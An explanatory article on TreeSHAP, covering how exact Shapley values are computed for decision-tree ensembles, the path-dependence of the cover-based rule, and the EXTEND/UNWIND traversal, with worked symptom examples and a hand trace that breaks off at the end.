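# TreeSHAP: exact Shapley values for decision trees and tree ensembles

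## Tree ensembles, Shapley values and the cost of computing them

TreeSHAP is a family of algorithms for explaining individual predictions of models made of decision trees. Given a model and one row of data, such as a patient's record, TreeSHAP assigns each input feature a number, and these numbers plus a fixed baseline add up to the model's output. The numbers are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. For an arbitrary model, the work of computing Shapley values roughly doubles with every added feature. TreeSHAP uses the structure of trees to compute the same values in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the model's size.

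Tree models are a common choice for tabular data, where each column means something on its own (age, blood pressure, income). In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found gradient-boosted trees more accurate than neural networks and linear models on all three of their medical datasets. A single small tree is easy to read, but their model for predicting how long a hospital procedure will take was too large for a person to read, with 530 trees, each up to ten tests deep.

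### How a tree predicts

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each internal node compares one feature of a row of data with a threshold, and the result sends the row left or right until it reaches a leaf. The number stored in the leaf is the prediction.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their Model A scores a patient's disease risk from two symptoms, testing first for fever and then for cough. A patient with both symptoms scores 80, and everyone else scores 0.

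Training software builds such a tree greedily, picking at each node the test that most reduces the prediction error on the training rows that reach it. It also records the number of those rows, called the node's *cover*. Suppose the training data for Model A held 400 patients, 100 for each of the four combinations of symptoms. The root has a cover of 400, the node for patients with fever has 200, and each leaf has 100. The average prediction at any node is the average of the leaf values below it, weighted by their covers. Among patients with fever it is (100 × 0 + 100 × 80) / 200 = 40, and over all patients it is 20.

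A tree ensemble sums or averages the outputs of many trees. In a random forest, each tree is trained on its own random sample of the data, and the forest averages their predictions. In gradient boosting, the trees are trained one after another, each to correct the errors left by the sum of the earlier trees. The two methods produce quite different trees, but with either one, an additive rule for dividing a prediction among the features can be applied to each tree separately and the results summed or averaged.

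### Gain, split counts and Saabas values

The oldest widely used measure of a feature's importance in a tree is *gain*, which goes back to a 1984 book by Leo Breiman and colleagues. Every split reduces the model's error on the training data, and a feature's gain is the total reduction from all the splits that use it. A cruder measure, the *split count*, is the number of those splits.

Both are global measures: they describe a feature's role over a whole dataset, so they can't explain an individual patient's score. Gain also has biases that *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems* (Loecher and Qi, 2021) describes as well-known and severe. Lundberg and colleagues cite a theoretical result in gain's favour: with infinitely many completely random, fully grown trees, it recovers the mutual information between a feature and the outcome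 (a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). Real ensembles don't meet these conditions, because they are finite and greedy training is far from random.

There were few ways to explain a single prediction. One could print the path a row takes through a tree, but that doesn't help with 530 trees. In a 2014 blog post, Ando Saabas described a better method, which follows the path and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature that the node tested. For a patient with fever and cough in Model A, the average starts at 20, rises to 40 after the test for fever, and ends at 80 after the test for cough, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. The credits always add up to the prediction minus the starting average, since the intermediate averages cancel. For a forest, one averages the credits over the trees.

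In the post, a copy of which is titled *Why model interpretation?*, Saabas compares the result with linear regression. A feature in linear regression has the same coefficient for every row, whereas its contribution in a tree depends on the path the row takes. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) had already described the same approach for classification forests.

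Model B adds 10 points to Model A's score for any patient who coughs, so a patient with both symptoms scores 90, one with cough alone scores 10, and the rest score 0. The average over all patients is now 25. Greedy training tests for cough first because that reduces mean squared error by 625, compared with 400 for testing for fever first. The path for a patient with both symptoms therefore goes from 25 to 50 after the test for cough and from 50 to 90 after the test for fever. Saabas's method gives cough a credit of 25, down from 40 in Model A, even though cough matters more in Model B.

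Gain fails in the same way. If the training labels equal the leaf values, cough's gain falls from 800 in Model A to 625 in Model B. Its split count also falls, from two to one, because these trees test the second feature on both branches.

Saabas's method gives a split near the top of a tree little credit when its effect depends on the features tested below it. If Model A required three symptoms for the score of 80, and all eight combinations were equally common, the average score would rise from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80 as the tree confirmed each symptom. Saabas's method would credit the symptoms with 10, 20 and 40, although all three affect the score equally. Lundberg and colleagues find this particularly troubling because greedy training tends to put the most important features at the top. They also proved that the problem disappears in an ideal case with infinitely many random, fully grown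 trees on yes/no features. Every order of testing then occurs equally often, so the biases average out and Saabas values equal Shapley values.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value does that averaging on purpose, for any model. It needs one ingredient first: a *value function* v(S), the rule that gives the model's prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With no features known, v(∅) is the baseline, and with all of them known, v is the actual prediction. For the patient with both symptoms in Model A, v is 20 with nothing known, 40 with either symptom known, and 80 with both. (The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so knowing about the fever tells one nothing about the cough, and the usual rules for unknown features all agree on these numbers.)

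Now reveal the features one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change in v at the moment it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With M features, that comes to

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change that i makes when it joins S. The first is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange those and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the ones that come after. With two features the weights are ½ and ½. With three they are ⅓ for the empty set, ⅙ for each set of one, and ⅓ for the set of both others.

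In Model A, cough adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, which averages to 30. In Model B, it adds 25 or 45, which averages to 35.

| Patient with fever and cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| v with nothing known | 20 | 25 |
| v with fever known | 40 | 45 |
| v with cough known | 40 | 50 |
| v with both known | 80 | 90 |
| Saabas credit to fever | 20 | 40 |
| Saabas credit to cough | 40 | 25 |
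| Shapley value of fever | 30 | 30 |
| Shapley value of cough | 30 | 35 |

Fever has the same effect in both models, adding 20 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second. Its Shapley value stays at 30, but its Saabas credit doubles.

### The properties that single out the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named these numbers SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values and argued for them on the basis of three properties.

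*Local accuracy* requires the baseline and the attributions to add up to the prediction, as 25 + 30 + 35 = 90 does for Model B. Saabas values also have this property. *Consistency* requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to v as before, whatever set of features it joins. Cough adds more in Model B than in Model A (25 against 20, and 45 against 40), so the drop in its Saabas value from 40 to 25 violates consistency. *Missingness* is close to a technicality. In the 2017 paper it means that a feature absent from the input gets zero, whereas in *Explainable AI for Trees* it means that a feature that never changes v gets zero.

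Lundberg and Lee then stated a theorem, drawn from game theory, that only the Shapley value has all three properties among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects. Shapley's proof had used three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* lists as efficiency (the same as local accuracy), symmetry and linearity. Linearity means that a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each game, which is why one can explain an ensemble tree by tree. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, showed that the Shapley value is also the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and "strongly monotonic", so linearity need not be an axiom. Lundberg and Lee's term for strong monotonicity is consistency.

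The remaining property is symmetry, which requires that two features with identical roles get identical credit. Consistency does not imply symmetry, although Lundberg and Lee dropped symmetry on the grounds that it does. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample. The rule fixes one order of features in advance, uses it for every model, and credits each feature with the change it makes in that order. This rule is locally accurate and consistent, and it gives missing features no credit, but it isn't the Shapley value. With fever always first, cough would get 40 in Model A and 45 in Model B, which satisfies consistency. But fever would get 20 in Model A, half as much as cough, although the two symptoms are interchangeable there. Lundberg and Lee's proof fails at a step where they swap two features, which is only legitimate if symmetry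 already holds.

The repair requires no change to TreeSHAP, because the Shapley value is already symmetric. Van Batenburg's thesis proves that it is the only rule with all four properties, provided that symmetry and consistency refer only to features present in the input. The thesis also shows that the weights in the 2017 theorem are off by one, so the attributions can fail to add up. The formula above, from the 2018 paper, is correct. Saabas's method is inconsistent because its order comes from the tree and can change when the model does, as it did between Model A and Model B. Lundberg and colleagues blame the use of a single order, but the counterexample shows that a single order preserves consistency if it stays fixed.

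A more important limit is that the theorem takes the value function v as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that the answer is unique for a fixed v, but that the choice of v is left open. Two people who choose different value functions can therefore both compute exact Shapley values for the same prediction and get different answers.

### The cost, and the way to TreeSHAP

Suppose one simply applies the formula. For each feature, the sum runs over all sets of the other M − 1 features, of which there are 2^(M−1), and each set needs two values of v. That makes 2^M evaluations per feature. Evaluating v for one tree can mean visiting every leaf, because a test on an unknown feature leaves both branches open. With T trees of up to L leaves each, and M features to explain, the total is on the order of T·L·M·2^M steps. (Lundberg and colleagues gave the figure as T·L·2^M in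 2018, without the extra M. That is the right count of leaf visits if one stores each value of v and reuses it for all the features.)

The number of trees and leaves adds to the running time, but the last factor, the number of feature subsets, makes the computation infeasible for models with many features. A model with 100 features has about 1.3 × 10^30 subsets, and a computer that processed a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years for a single prediction. Exact computation is NP-hard for arbitrary models, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

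Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to individual predictions before the name SHAP existed, got around this by evaluating the model on a random sample of cases and filling in unknown features with values from the training data. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper added Kernel SHAP, which estimates all the values at once through a weighted linear regression and needs fewer runs of the model for similar accuracy. Both methods work on any model, but their answers vary slightly from run to run, and removing this noise takes a lot of computation. Lundberg and colleagues worked out that reducing it to below 1% of the tenth-largest feature effect in a kidney disease model with 333 features would have taken almost two days of processor time for all the explanations in their experiments. This was their smallest medical dataset.

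Restricting the problem to tree models makes exact Shapley values much faster to compute. Later in 2017, Lundberg and Lee presented the first TreeSHAP algorithm in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*. It computes the values exactly in T·L·D² steps for T trees with at most L leaves each and a maximum depth of D. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 1,024 leaves each, that is about 100 million steps, and the number of features has little effect on the total. Lundberg and Lee added the algorithm to XGBoost, a popular package for boosted trees, which had previously used Saabas's method to explain single predictions. The 2018 paper extended the algorithm to interactions between features and reported that LightGBM, a second package, had included it. The 2019 preprint, published as a journal article in 2020, added the medical applications and a second algorithm with a different value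 function.

Computing Shapley values therefore requires a rule for features treated as unknown, which the user chooses, knowingly or not. TreeSHAP has two versions with different rules. The path-dependent version averages over unknown features using the cover counts stored in the tree, while the background-data version fills them in from a set of reference rows.

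## What a tree predicts when some features are unknown

The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP takes everything it needs from the tree itself. To find v(S), one starts at the root with the row of data in question and works downwards. At a node that tests a feature in S, the row goes left or right as in an ordinary prediction. At a node that tests any other feature, one follows both branches and averages the two results, weighted by the covers of the two child nodes. If G stands for the result at a node and n for its cover, the rule is:

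- at a leaf, G is the stored value;
- at a node whose feature is in S, G is the result at the child to which the row goes;
- at any other node, G = (n_left × G_left + n_right × G_right) / (n_left + n_right).

The value v(S) is G at the root.

The rule gives the model's actual prediction when every feature is known and the average prediction over the training rows when none is. Neither value is disputed, so the difference between them is correct, and any error is in how the rule divides that difference among the features.

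### A patient with two linked symptoms

Fever and cough were independent in the earlier example, but real symptoms tend to occur together. Suppose that of 100 patients, 40 have neither symptom, 10 have only a fever, 10 have only a cough, and 40 have both. Model A still outputs 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else.

A tree whose first test is for fever sends 50 patients to each side. Everyone without a fever scores 0, so that branch can end there. The tree then tests the 50 patients with a fever for a cough, and 40 of them have one.

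For a patient with both symptoms, v with nothing known is the overall average, 40/100 × 80 = 32. If only the fever is known, the patient goes to the fever side, where 40 of 50 patients cough, so v is 40/50 × 80 = 64. If only the cough is known, the calculation follows both branches at the root and weights each by its share of the patients, which is half. The known cough leads to the score of 80 on the fever side, and the other side gives 0, so v is 40. If both are known, v is 80.

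Fever therefore adds 32 if it comes first (64 − 32) and 40 if it comes second (80 − 40), so its Shapley value is the average, 36. Cough adds 8 if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 12. The two values add up to 48, the difference between the prediction of 80 and the baseline of 32.

### One product for each leaf

Only one path leads to each leaf, so each leaf's contribution to v(S) can be calculated separately. The contribution is the leaf's stored value multiplied by one factor for each test on the path. If the tested feature is unknown, the factor is p, the fraction of the training rows at that node that took the path's branch. If the feature is known, the factor is 1 if the row being explained would take that branch and 0 if it wouldn't.

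It helps to begin with all features unknown. The fractions along the path then multiply to the leaf's cover divided by the root's, because the covers in between cancel. Learning feature j replaces each of its fractions with 1 or 0. That is the same as multiplying the leaf's share by a factor qⱼ, which is the product of 1/p over all tests of j on the path if the row passes them all, and 0 if it fails any of them. A feature that the path never tests has a factor of 1. Altogether,

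v(S) = Σ (leaf value) × (leaf cover / root cover) × Π qⱼ

where the sum runs over the leaves of the tree and the product over the features j in S. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, and Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, both start from this form to derive faster algorithms.

In the fever-first tree, only the leaf for patients with both symptoms has a value other than 0. When neither feature is known, this leaf contributes 80 × 40/100 = 32 to the prediction. The factor for fever is 1/0.5 = 2, and the factor for cough is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The prediction is therefore 32 with neither feature known, 32 × 2 = 64 with only fever known, 32 × 1.25 = 40 with only cough known, and 32 × 2 × 1.25 = 80 with both known, the same values as before.

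A path can test one feature several times, but the feature still has only one factor per leaf. If a path tests whether a patient is over 40 (p = 0.5) and later whether the patient is over 60 (p = 0.4), the factor for age is 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5 for a patient of 70, and 0 for a patient of 50, who fails the second test. The product can therefore have far fewer factors than the path has tests. In one XGBoost model that Wettenstein and colleagues used as a benchmark, the longest path had 28 tests, but no path tested more than 13 different features.

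The product form also makes the Shapley value easier to compute. Learning feature i multiplies a leaf's share by qᵢ, so the share changes by (qᵢ − 1) times its previous value. When a path has only two features, the other one is still unknown in half of the orders (factor 1) and already known in the other half (factor q). The leaf contributes 32 × (2 − 1) × (1 + 1.25)/2 = 36 to the Shapley value of fever and 32 × (1.25 − 1) × (1 + 2)/2 = 12 to that of cough. With more features on the path, the last factor becomes a weighted average over all subsets of the other features. The polynomial-time algorithm computes that average without listing the subsets.

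### The same scores from a different tree

A tree that tests for cough first gives every patient the same score as one that tests for fever first, and it reduces the training error by the same amount at each step, so training software has to choose between them arbitrarily. But testing for cough first swaps the two factors. Cough then has the factor 2 and fever 1.25, so cough gets 36 and fever gets 12.

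Two other rules for unknown features avoid this. The marginal expectation draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known ones. Half of all patients cough, so with only the fever known, the marginal expectation is 0.5 × 80 = 40. The conditional expectation draws the unknown features from their distribution among patients who share the known ones. Of the patients with a fever, 80% cough, so the conditional expectation is 0.8 × 80 = 64.

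| Patient with both symptoms | Fever-first tree | Cough-first tree | Marginal expectation | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v with nothing known | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| v with fever known | 64 | 40 | 40 | 64 |
| v with cough known | 40 | 64 | 40 | 64 |
| v with both known | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Shapley value of fever | 36 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Shapley value of cough | 12 | 36 | 24 | 24 |

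The marginal and conditional expectations give different values of v, but both attribute 24 to each symptom, because the symptoms are interchangeable in the data and in the score and their attributions must add up to 48. The path-dependent version breaks this symmetry by using the conditional expectation for the symptom at the root and the marginal expectation for the symptom below it.

This happens because the covers below a node count only the rows that passed the tests above it. The estimate for cough therefore depends on whether the patient has a fever, as it should under the conditional expectation. But knowing whether the patient coughs doesn't change the weights at the root, where the tree splits on fever. The rule still averages the two sides equally, although 40 of the 50 patients who cough have a fever.

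The path-dependent version therefore lacks implementation invariance, the property that two models with identical outputs get identical attributions. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because the two trees define different value functions v. For the same reason, the method still satisfies consistency in the formal sense.

Averaging over all orders doesn't help here either, because the dependence on the tree's order is already in v. Saabas's method, which uses only the order of the tests in the tree, gives fever 32 and cough 16 in the fever-first tree. The other order gives fever 40 and cough 8. The Shapley values are the averages, 36 and 12, which are further from an equal division than the Saabas values.

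The two trees also give different values for patients with only one symptom. For a patient with only a fever, the fever-first tree gives 16 for fever and −48 for cough, while the cough-first tree gives 4 and −36. For a patient with only a cough, the cough-first tree gives 16 for cough and −48 for fever, while the fever-first tree gives 4 and −36. The trees give the same values only for the 40 patients with neither symptom, with −16 for each symptom.

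### What the rule estimates

Lundberg and colleagues present the recursion as an estimate of the conditional expectation. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Jerome Friedman, who proposed it in 2001 as a fast way to compute partial dependence functions, which are marginal expectations. The same calculation has therefore been used to approximate two different quantities, and it generally equals neither when features are correlated.

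Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022) explain in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* why TreeSHAP's rule can differ from the conditional expectation. For a tree, the conditional expectation depends on the probability of reaching each leaf given the known features. That probability is the product, over the tests on the path, of the probability of each outcome given the earlier outcomes and the values of the known features. For a test of an unknown feature, TreeSHAP instead uses the cover fraction, which accounts for the earlier outcomes but not for the values of the known features. Zhou and colleagues call this the path dependency problem. They address it by fitting a small machine learning model at each node to predict the branch from the known features, which adds a good deal of computation.

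Even a feature at the root affects the estimate only through the result of its test. If the root asks whether a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees, the estimate uses the same covers further down for a temperature of 38.1 as for one of 40, although a cough may be much more common at 40. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*. A tree's thresholds divide the input space into a grid of boxes. Path-dependent and marginal attributions are constant within each box, while conditional attributions can vary.

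Often no formula can recover the right values from the covers, because the tree doesn't store enough information. The marginal value of 40 for a known fever depends on how many of all the patients cough. The fever-first tree records this only for the patients with a fever, since it never tests the others for cough. The conditional value of 64 for a known cough depends on the same missing count. Filom and colleagues show that marginal attributions generally require the probability of every box in the grid, but a leaf can span several boxes. The exception is a tree that applies the same test at every node of a given level, as the CatBoost package's trees do by default. Its leaves coincide with the boxes, and Filom and colleagues derive a formula for marginal Shapley values that needs only the numbers stored in such a tree.

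### Two nearly equal trees that rank the features differently

The two symptom trees are an exact tie, but Filom and colleagues construct a case without symmetry. It uses two features, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The prediction is 2.03 if x₂ is negative. If x₂ is positive, the prediction is 1 when x₁ is negative and 2 when x₁ is positive. One tree tests x₂ first, then tests x₁ only if x₂ is positive. The other tests x₁ first, then x₂ on both branches.

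Both features are negative in 33% of the data, only x₂ is negative in 1%, only x₁ is negative in 27%, and both are positive in 39%. With these proportions, the two possible first splits are almost equally good, since splitting on x₂ leaves a variance of 0.160 and splitting on x₁ leaves 0.158. A slightly different sample could therefore change which split the training software chooses.

For the 27% of rows where only x₁ is negative, the prediction of 1 is 0.74 below the average. If the tree tests x₂ first, the attributions are −0.49 for x₁ and −0.25 for x₂. If it tests x₁ first, they are −0.29 and −0.45, so the ranking of the two features reverses. The marginal expectation gives −0.40 and −0.35 for both trees.

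Filom and colleagues note that US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. If a lender took those factors from path-dependent values, the stated reason could depend on which of two equivalent trees the software built.

### More data does not close the gap

In the symptom example, a thousand times as many patients in the same proportions would leave every cover fraction unchanged, so fever would still get 36 or 12. Liu and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3.1 that two trees can make identical predictions but have different path-dependent values, and that these values need not converge to the marginal ones, however much data one uses to compute the covers.

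Two trees that make the same predictions can give a feature path-dependent Shapley values with opposite signs. In one example, two features are each either low or high. Both are low in 20% of cases, both are high in 60%, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 10%. The prediction is 10 if the features match and −5 if they don't. For a row where both are low, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the first feature 4.25 if the tree splits on it first and −1.25 if the tree splits on the other feature first. The first feature's marginal Shapley value is 1.5 for both trees.

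In the tree that splits on the first feature at the root, two thirds of the rows on the low side are also low on the second feature (20% out of 30%). The error arises because the rule uses this fraction as a weight, while the marginal expectation uses the share of all rows that are low on the second feature, which is 30%. More data doesn't remove the error because it only makes the estimate of the two thirds more precise. Both trees have all four leaves, so the 30% can be computed from their covers, but the rule doesn't use it.

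An ensemble could in principle average out such errors. For example, a forest with equal numbers of fever-first and cough-first trees would give each symptom 24. To test realistic ensembles, Liu and colleagues simulated data with two normally distributed features, x₁ and x₂, that had a correlation of 0.3. The outcome was x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ plus random noise. They drew 500 or 5,000 rows, tuned and trained an XGBoost model, and measured the mean squared error of the estimated attributions to x₁ against the model's true marginal values. They repeated this 100 times for each sample size.

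The error of the path-dependent version did not shrink as the number of rows rose from 500 to 5,000, while the error of FastPD, the paper's own algorithm for averaging over background data, fell substantially. In another simulation, with eight features and a correlation of 0.7, the path-dependent version did noticeably worse. So averaging over the trees of a boosted model did not remove the error, at least for this kind of function.

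They also compared the two approaches on 96 real datasets, ranking main effects and interactions, the components from which SHAP values are built, by average size. For components that at least one method placed in its top five, the cover-based rule differed from an average over the full data by more than 30% in 33 datasets. An average over just 100 random rows differed by that much in 9. The errors in SHAP values themselves may be larger or smaller, because errors in several components can add up or cancel, but these results suggest that the problem is common outside constructed examples.

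All of these comparisons take the marginal expectation as the target, but Lundberg and colleagues meant the method to approximate the conditional one. Zhou and colleagues tested it against conditional expectations, using simulated data with computable true values. They averaged the absolute TreeSHAP values of each feature and compared the result with the feature's true share of importance. In a linear model with 13 features, the relative squared error was 0.004 at correlations of 0 and 0.4 but 0.15 at a correlation of 0.9. In a smaller model with interactions, the errors at the same three correlations were 0.03, 0.05 and 0.18. Part of this error arises because the true shares divide up the variance of the predictions, which is different from averaging absolute values. That may be why the error isn't zero without correlation, but it can't easily explain why the error grows so much as the correlation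 rises.

The same simulation shows a second departure from the conditional expectation. Two features in the linear model did not affect the outcome but were correlated with features that did. At a correlation of 0.9, their true shares were 5.5% and 3.7%, but TreeSHAP gave them less than 0.1% each. This is unavoidable with the product form, because a feature that no path tests has a factor of 1 everywhere, so learning its value never changes v. The dispute between marginal and conditional expectations is partly about whether such a feature deserves any credit.

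### When the rule is right, and why people use it

The rule is correct if the features are independent, because the fraction of rows that pass a test then depends only on earlier tests of the same feature. Multiplying the fractions for one feature along a path gives the probability that its value falls in the range the leaf requires, wherever in the tree the tests occur. The marginal and conditional expectations are also equal under independence, so the path-dependent value equals both. In the earlier example, fever and cough therefore get 30 each, whichever the tree tests first.

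The rule also gives the marginal value, whatever the correlations, for a tree that tests only one feature. There v takes only two values, the average prediction and the actual one, and the rule always computes both correctly. An ensemble of such trees is therefore unaffected by path dependence. Correlation makes a difference only where a tree combines the correlated features, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes slightly too far when it states that the path-dependent and background-data versions give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

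Even independent features show some chance correlation in a finite sample. Liu and colleagues found the path-dependent version reliable for uncorrelated features but still less accurate than averaging over all the training rows. Deep in a tree, the cover fractions are calculated from the few rows that reached those nodes, while an average over background data can use every row for every estimate.

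The case for the rule is mostly practical. It needs no data apart from the model, so someone who has received a model without its training data can still explain its predictions. Users also don't have to choose a reference set, so two people with the same model file get the same numbers. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent trees can get different explanations, but they describe the path-dependent version as the most widely used in practice because it is efficient.

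The path-dependent version can be much faster than the standard background-data version. Its running time includes a factor of the squared depth, where the standard background-data version has the number of reference rows. For trees of depth 6, that is a factor of 36 against the 100 to 1,000 reference rows that the software's documentation recommends, according to Filom and colleagues. Liu and colleagues timed both versions on 8,000 rows with a model of 20 trees of depth 5, using all 8,000 rows as the reference set. The path-dependent version took 0.09 seconds and the standard background-data version took 295 seconds. FastPD took 1.3 seconds, so for trees this shallow, speed is a weaker argument for the cover-based rule than it used to be.

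## The traversal that handles every subset of features at once

The path-dependent version goes through each tree only once per prediction. Lundberg and colleagues compare this to running the recursion for v(S) on all 2^M subsets at the same time. On the way down to each leaf, the algorithm keeps a short list of numbers, which it then uses to calculate how much that leaf adds to the Shapley value of each feature on the path.

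Each feature on the path has two numbers. The *zero fraction*, z, is the product of the path's cover fractions at the feature's tests. The *one fraction*, o, is 1 if the row passes all of those tests and 0 otherwise. Their ratio, o/z, is the factor q from the previous section. For a set S of known features, the leaf's *share* is the fraction of its stored value that enters v(S). It is the product of o for each feature on the path that is in S and z for each one that is not.

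Learning feature i replaces zᵢ with oᵢ. The leaf therefore adds the following amount to the Shapley value of i:

(leaf value) × (oᵢ − zᵢ) × Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × (share for S)

Here d is the number of different features on the path, the sum runs over all subsets S of the other d − 1 features, and the share leaves out i.

This formula uses d where the general formula used M, the number of features in the model. *Fast TreeSHAP* (Yang, 2021) proves that the two agree. A feature that the path never tests doesn't change the share, so we can add the weight of each set that contains it to the weight of the same set without it. Suppose a model has three features and the path tests two of them. The empty set has a weight of ⅓, and the set with only the untested feature has a weight of ⅙. They add up to ½, which is the weight of the empty set when there are two features. Repeating this step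 removes the untested features one by one.

This helps a great deal with wide datasets, because a path that tests 10 features involves only those 10, even if the model has 1,000. But the number of subsets still doubles with each feature added to the path.

### Why one running total is not enough

Shapley weights depend on the size of the set, so, as Lundberg and colleagues point out, the traversal cannot simply add up the shares of all the sets on the way down. That would take only one multiplication by (z + o) per feature, but the single total would mix sets of different sizes.

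The table below shows two leaves whose paths test three features. The third feature is the one being explained, and the shares are for the other two. At leaf 1, the row passes the tests on both of those features, with zero fractions (z) of 0.2 and 0.1. At leaf 2, it fails the test on the first feature (z = 0.8) and passes the test on the second (z = 0.65).

| Known features | Shapley weight | Share at leaf 1 | Share at leaf 2 |
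|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | ⅓ | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Only the first | ⅙ | 0.10 | 0 |
| Only the second | ⅙ | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Both | ⅓ | 1 | 0 |
| Plain total | | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Weighted total | | 0.39 | 0.31 |

The plain totals are equal, but the correct weighted total is about a quarter larger at leaf 1. (With only two features on the path, a single total would be enough, because both weights are ½.)

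Subsets of the same size have the same weight, so the algorithm can keep one total for each size. For a path with 10 features, it keeps 11 totals instead of handling 1,024 subsets separately.

### EXTEND: adding a feature to the path

The algorithm stores these totals in a *path record*. The record has one entry for each distinct feature tested so far, containing the feature's index, its z and its o. It also has a list of weights, w[0], w[1] and so on, one for each possible number of known features. The published pseudocode stores one weight in each entry, which can be confusing because the weight belongs to a subset size, not to the feature stored with it. The record starts with a placeholder entry with z = o = 1, so a record of m features has m + 1 weights.

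After m features, w[k] is the average share over all sets of k of those features, divided by m + 1. Yang gives the equivalent closed form:

w[k] = [ k! (m − k)! / (m + 1)! ] × (total share of all sets of size k)

The factor in brackets is the Shapley weight for m + 1 features, although the record has only m. The list therefore gives what is needed to explain one more feature added to these m.

The procedure that adds the m-th feature is called EXTEND. It appends a zero to the list and then, with k running from m − 1 down to 0, makes two changes at each step:

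- w[k+1] gains o × w[k] × (k + 1)/(m + 1);
- w[k] becomes z × w[k] × (m − k)/(m + 1).

Every old set of size k produces two new sets. One includes the new feature, so its size is k + 1 and its share is multiplied by o. The other leaves it out, so its size stays at k and its share is multiplied by z.

The fractions come from the orders in which features can arrive. Take an order of the m − 1 old features and the feature to explain, with k old features before the feature to explain. The new feature can go into any of m + 1 places in this order. It counts as known in the k + 1 places before the feature to explain, and as unknown in the m − k places after it. The two fractions, (k + 1)/(m + 1) and (m − k)/(m + 1), add up to 1, so a feature with z = o = 1 leaves the sum of the weights unchanged.

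The loop must also run from high k to low k, so that w[k+1] has already been rescaled when the old w[k] contributes to it. That contribution must come before the second change overwrites w[k].

### UNWIND: taking a feature out again

At a leaf, the list covers all the features on the path, but the formula for feature i uses the sum over sets of the other features. UNWIND removes one feature from the list by solving the EXTEND equations backwards. We write w′ for the list without that feature and m for the number of features before removal.

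If the feature has o = 1, the largest set is the place to start, because only one term contributed to it:

w′[m−1] = w[m] × (m + 1)/m

Each smaller size then follows from the one above it, for k from m − 1 down to 1:

w′[k−1] = ( w[k] − z × w′[k] × (m − k)/(m + 1) ) × (m + 1)/k

If the feature has o = 0, sets that include it contribute nothing, and each weight needs only a division:

w′[k] = w[k] × (m + 1) / ( z × (m − k) )

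These subtractions and divisions can magnify rounding errors on long paths, which later algorithms avoid.

UNWIND can remove any feature, wherever it is on the path, because the closed form for w[k] doesn't depend on the order of the features. Each feature supplies one factor to every share, as in the product form that Wettenstein and colleagues start from, and factors can be multiplied in or divided out in any order. EXTEND and UNWIND therefore commute, meaning that adding one feature and removing another gives the same list in either order.

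With UNWIND, the algorithm can therefore keep one list for all the features on the path and wait until the leaf to remove each one. The alternative would be to keep a separate list for each feature, with that feature left out, and update every list at every node.

Once feature i is out, the sum of the remaining weights is exactly the weighted sum in the leaf formula. The update is therefore

φᵢ gains (sum of w′) × (oᵢ − zᵢ) × (leaf value)

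### The order of the steps

The complete algorithm starts at the root with the placeholder and a single weight of 1, and visits every node of the tree. At each node below the root, it copies the parent's record and calls EXTEND with the feature that the parent tested. Its next step depends on the type of node.

1. At a leaf, it goes through the features in the record. For each one, it calls UNWIND, adds up the weights and updates the feature's attribution as above.
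2. At an internal node, it checks which branch the row would take, and then visits both children. The child on the row's branch gets o = 1 and the other gets o = 0. In both cases, z is the child's cover divided by the node's.

Each child needs its own copy of the record, since changes made on one branch would otherwise corrupt the other. The algorithm has to visit the branches the row doesn't take because the row could reach them if some of its features were unknown.

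The documentation of SHAP, the Python package for computing these values, includes a version of the algorithm written for easy reading. It returns one number for each of the M features, followed by the baseline.

That code also distinguishes a missing value from an unknown feature. If a patient's temperature is missing, the row follows the model's default branch for missing values, with o = 1. Its absence then counts as information about the patient, and temperature can get an attribution like any other feature.

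### A trace by hand

In the fever-first tree from the previous section, only the leaf with value 80 contributes. On its path, fever has z = 0.5 and cough has z = 0.8. For a patient with both symptoms, o = 1 for both features.

| Step | w[0] | w[1] | w[2] | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | | 1 |
| EXTEND with fever | 0.25 | 0.5 | | 0.75 |
| EXTEND with cough | 0.133 | 0.217 | 0.333 | 0.683 |
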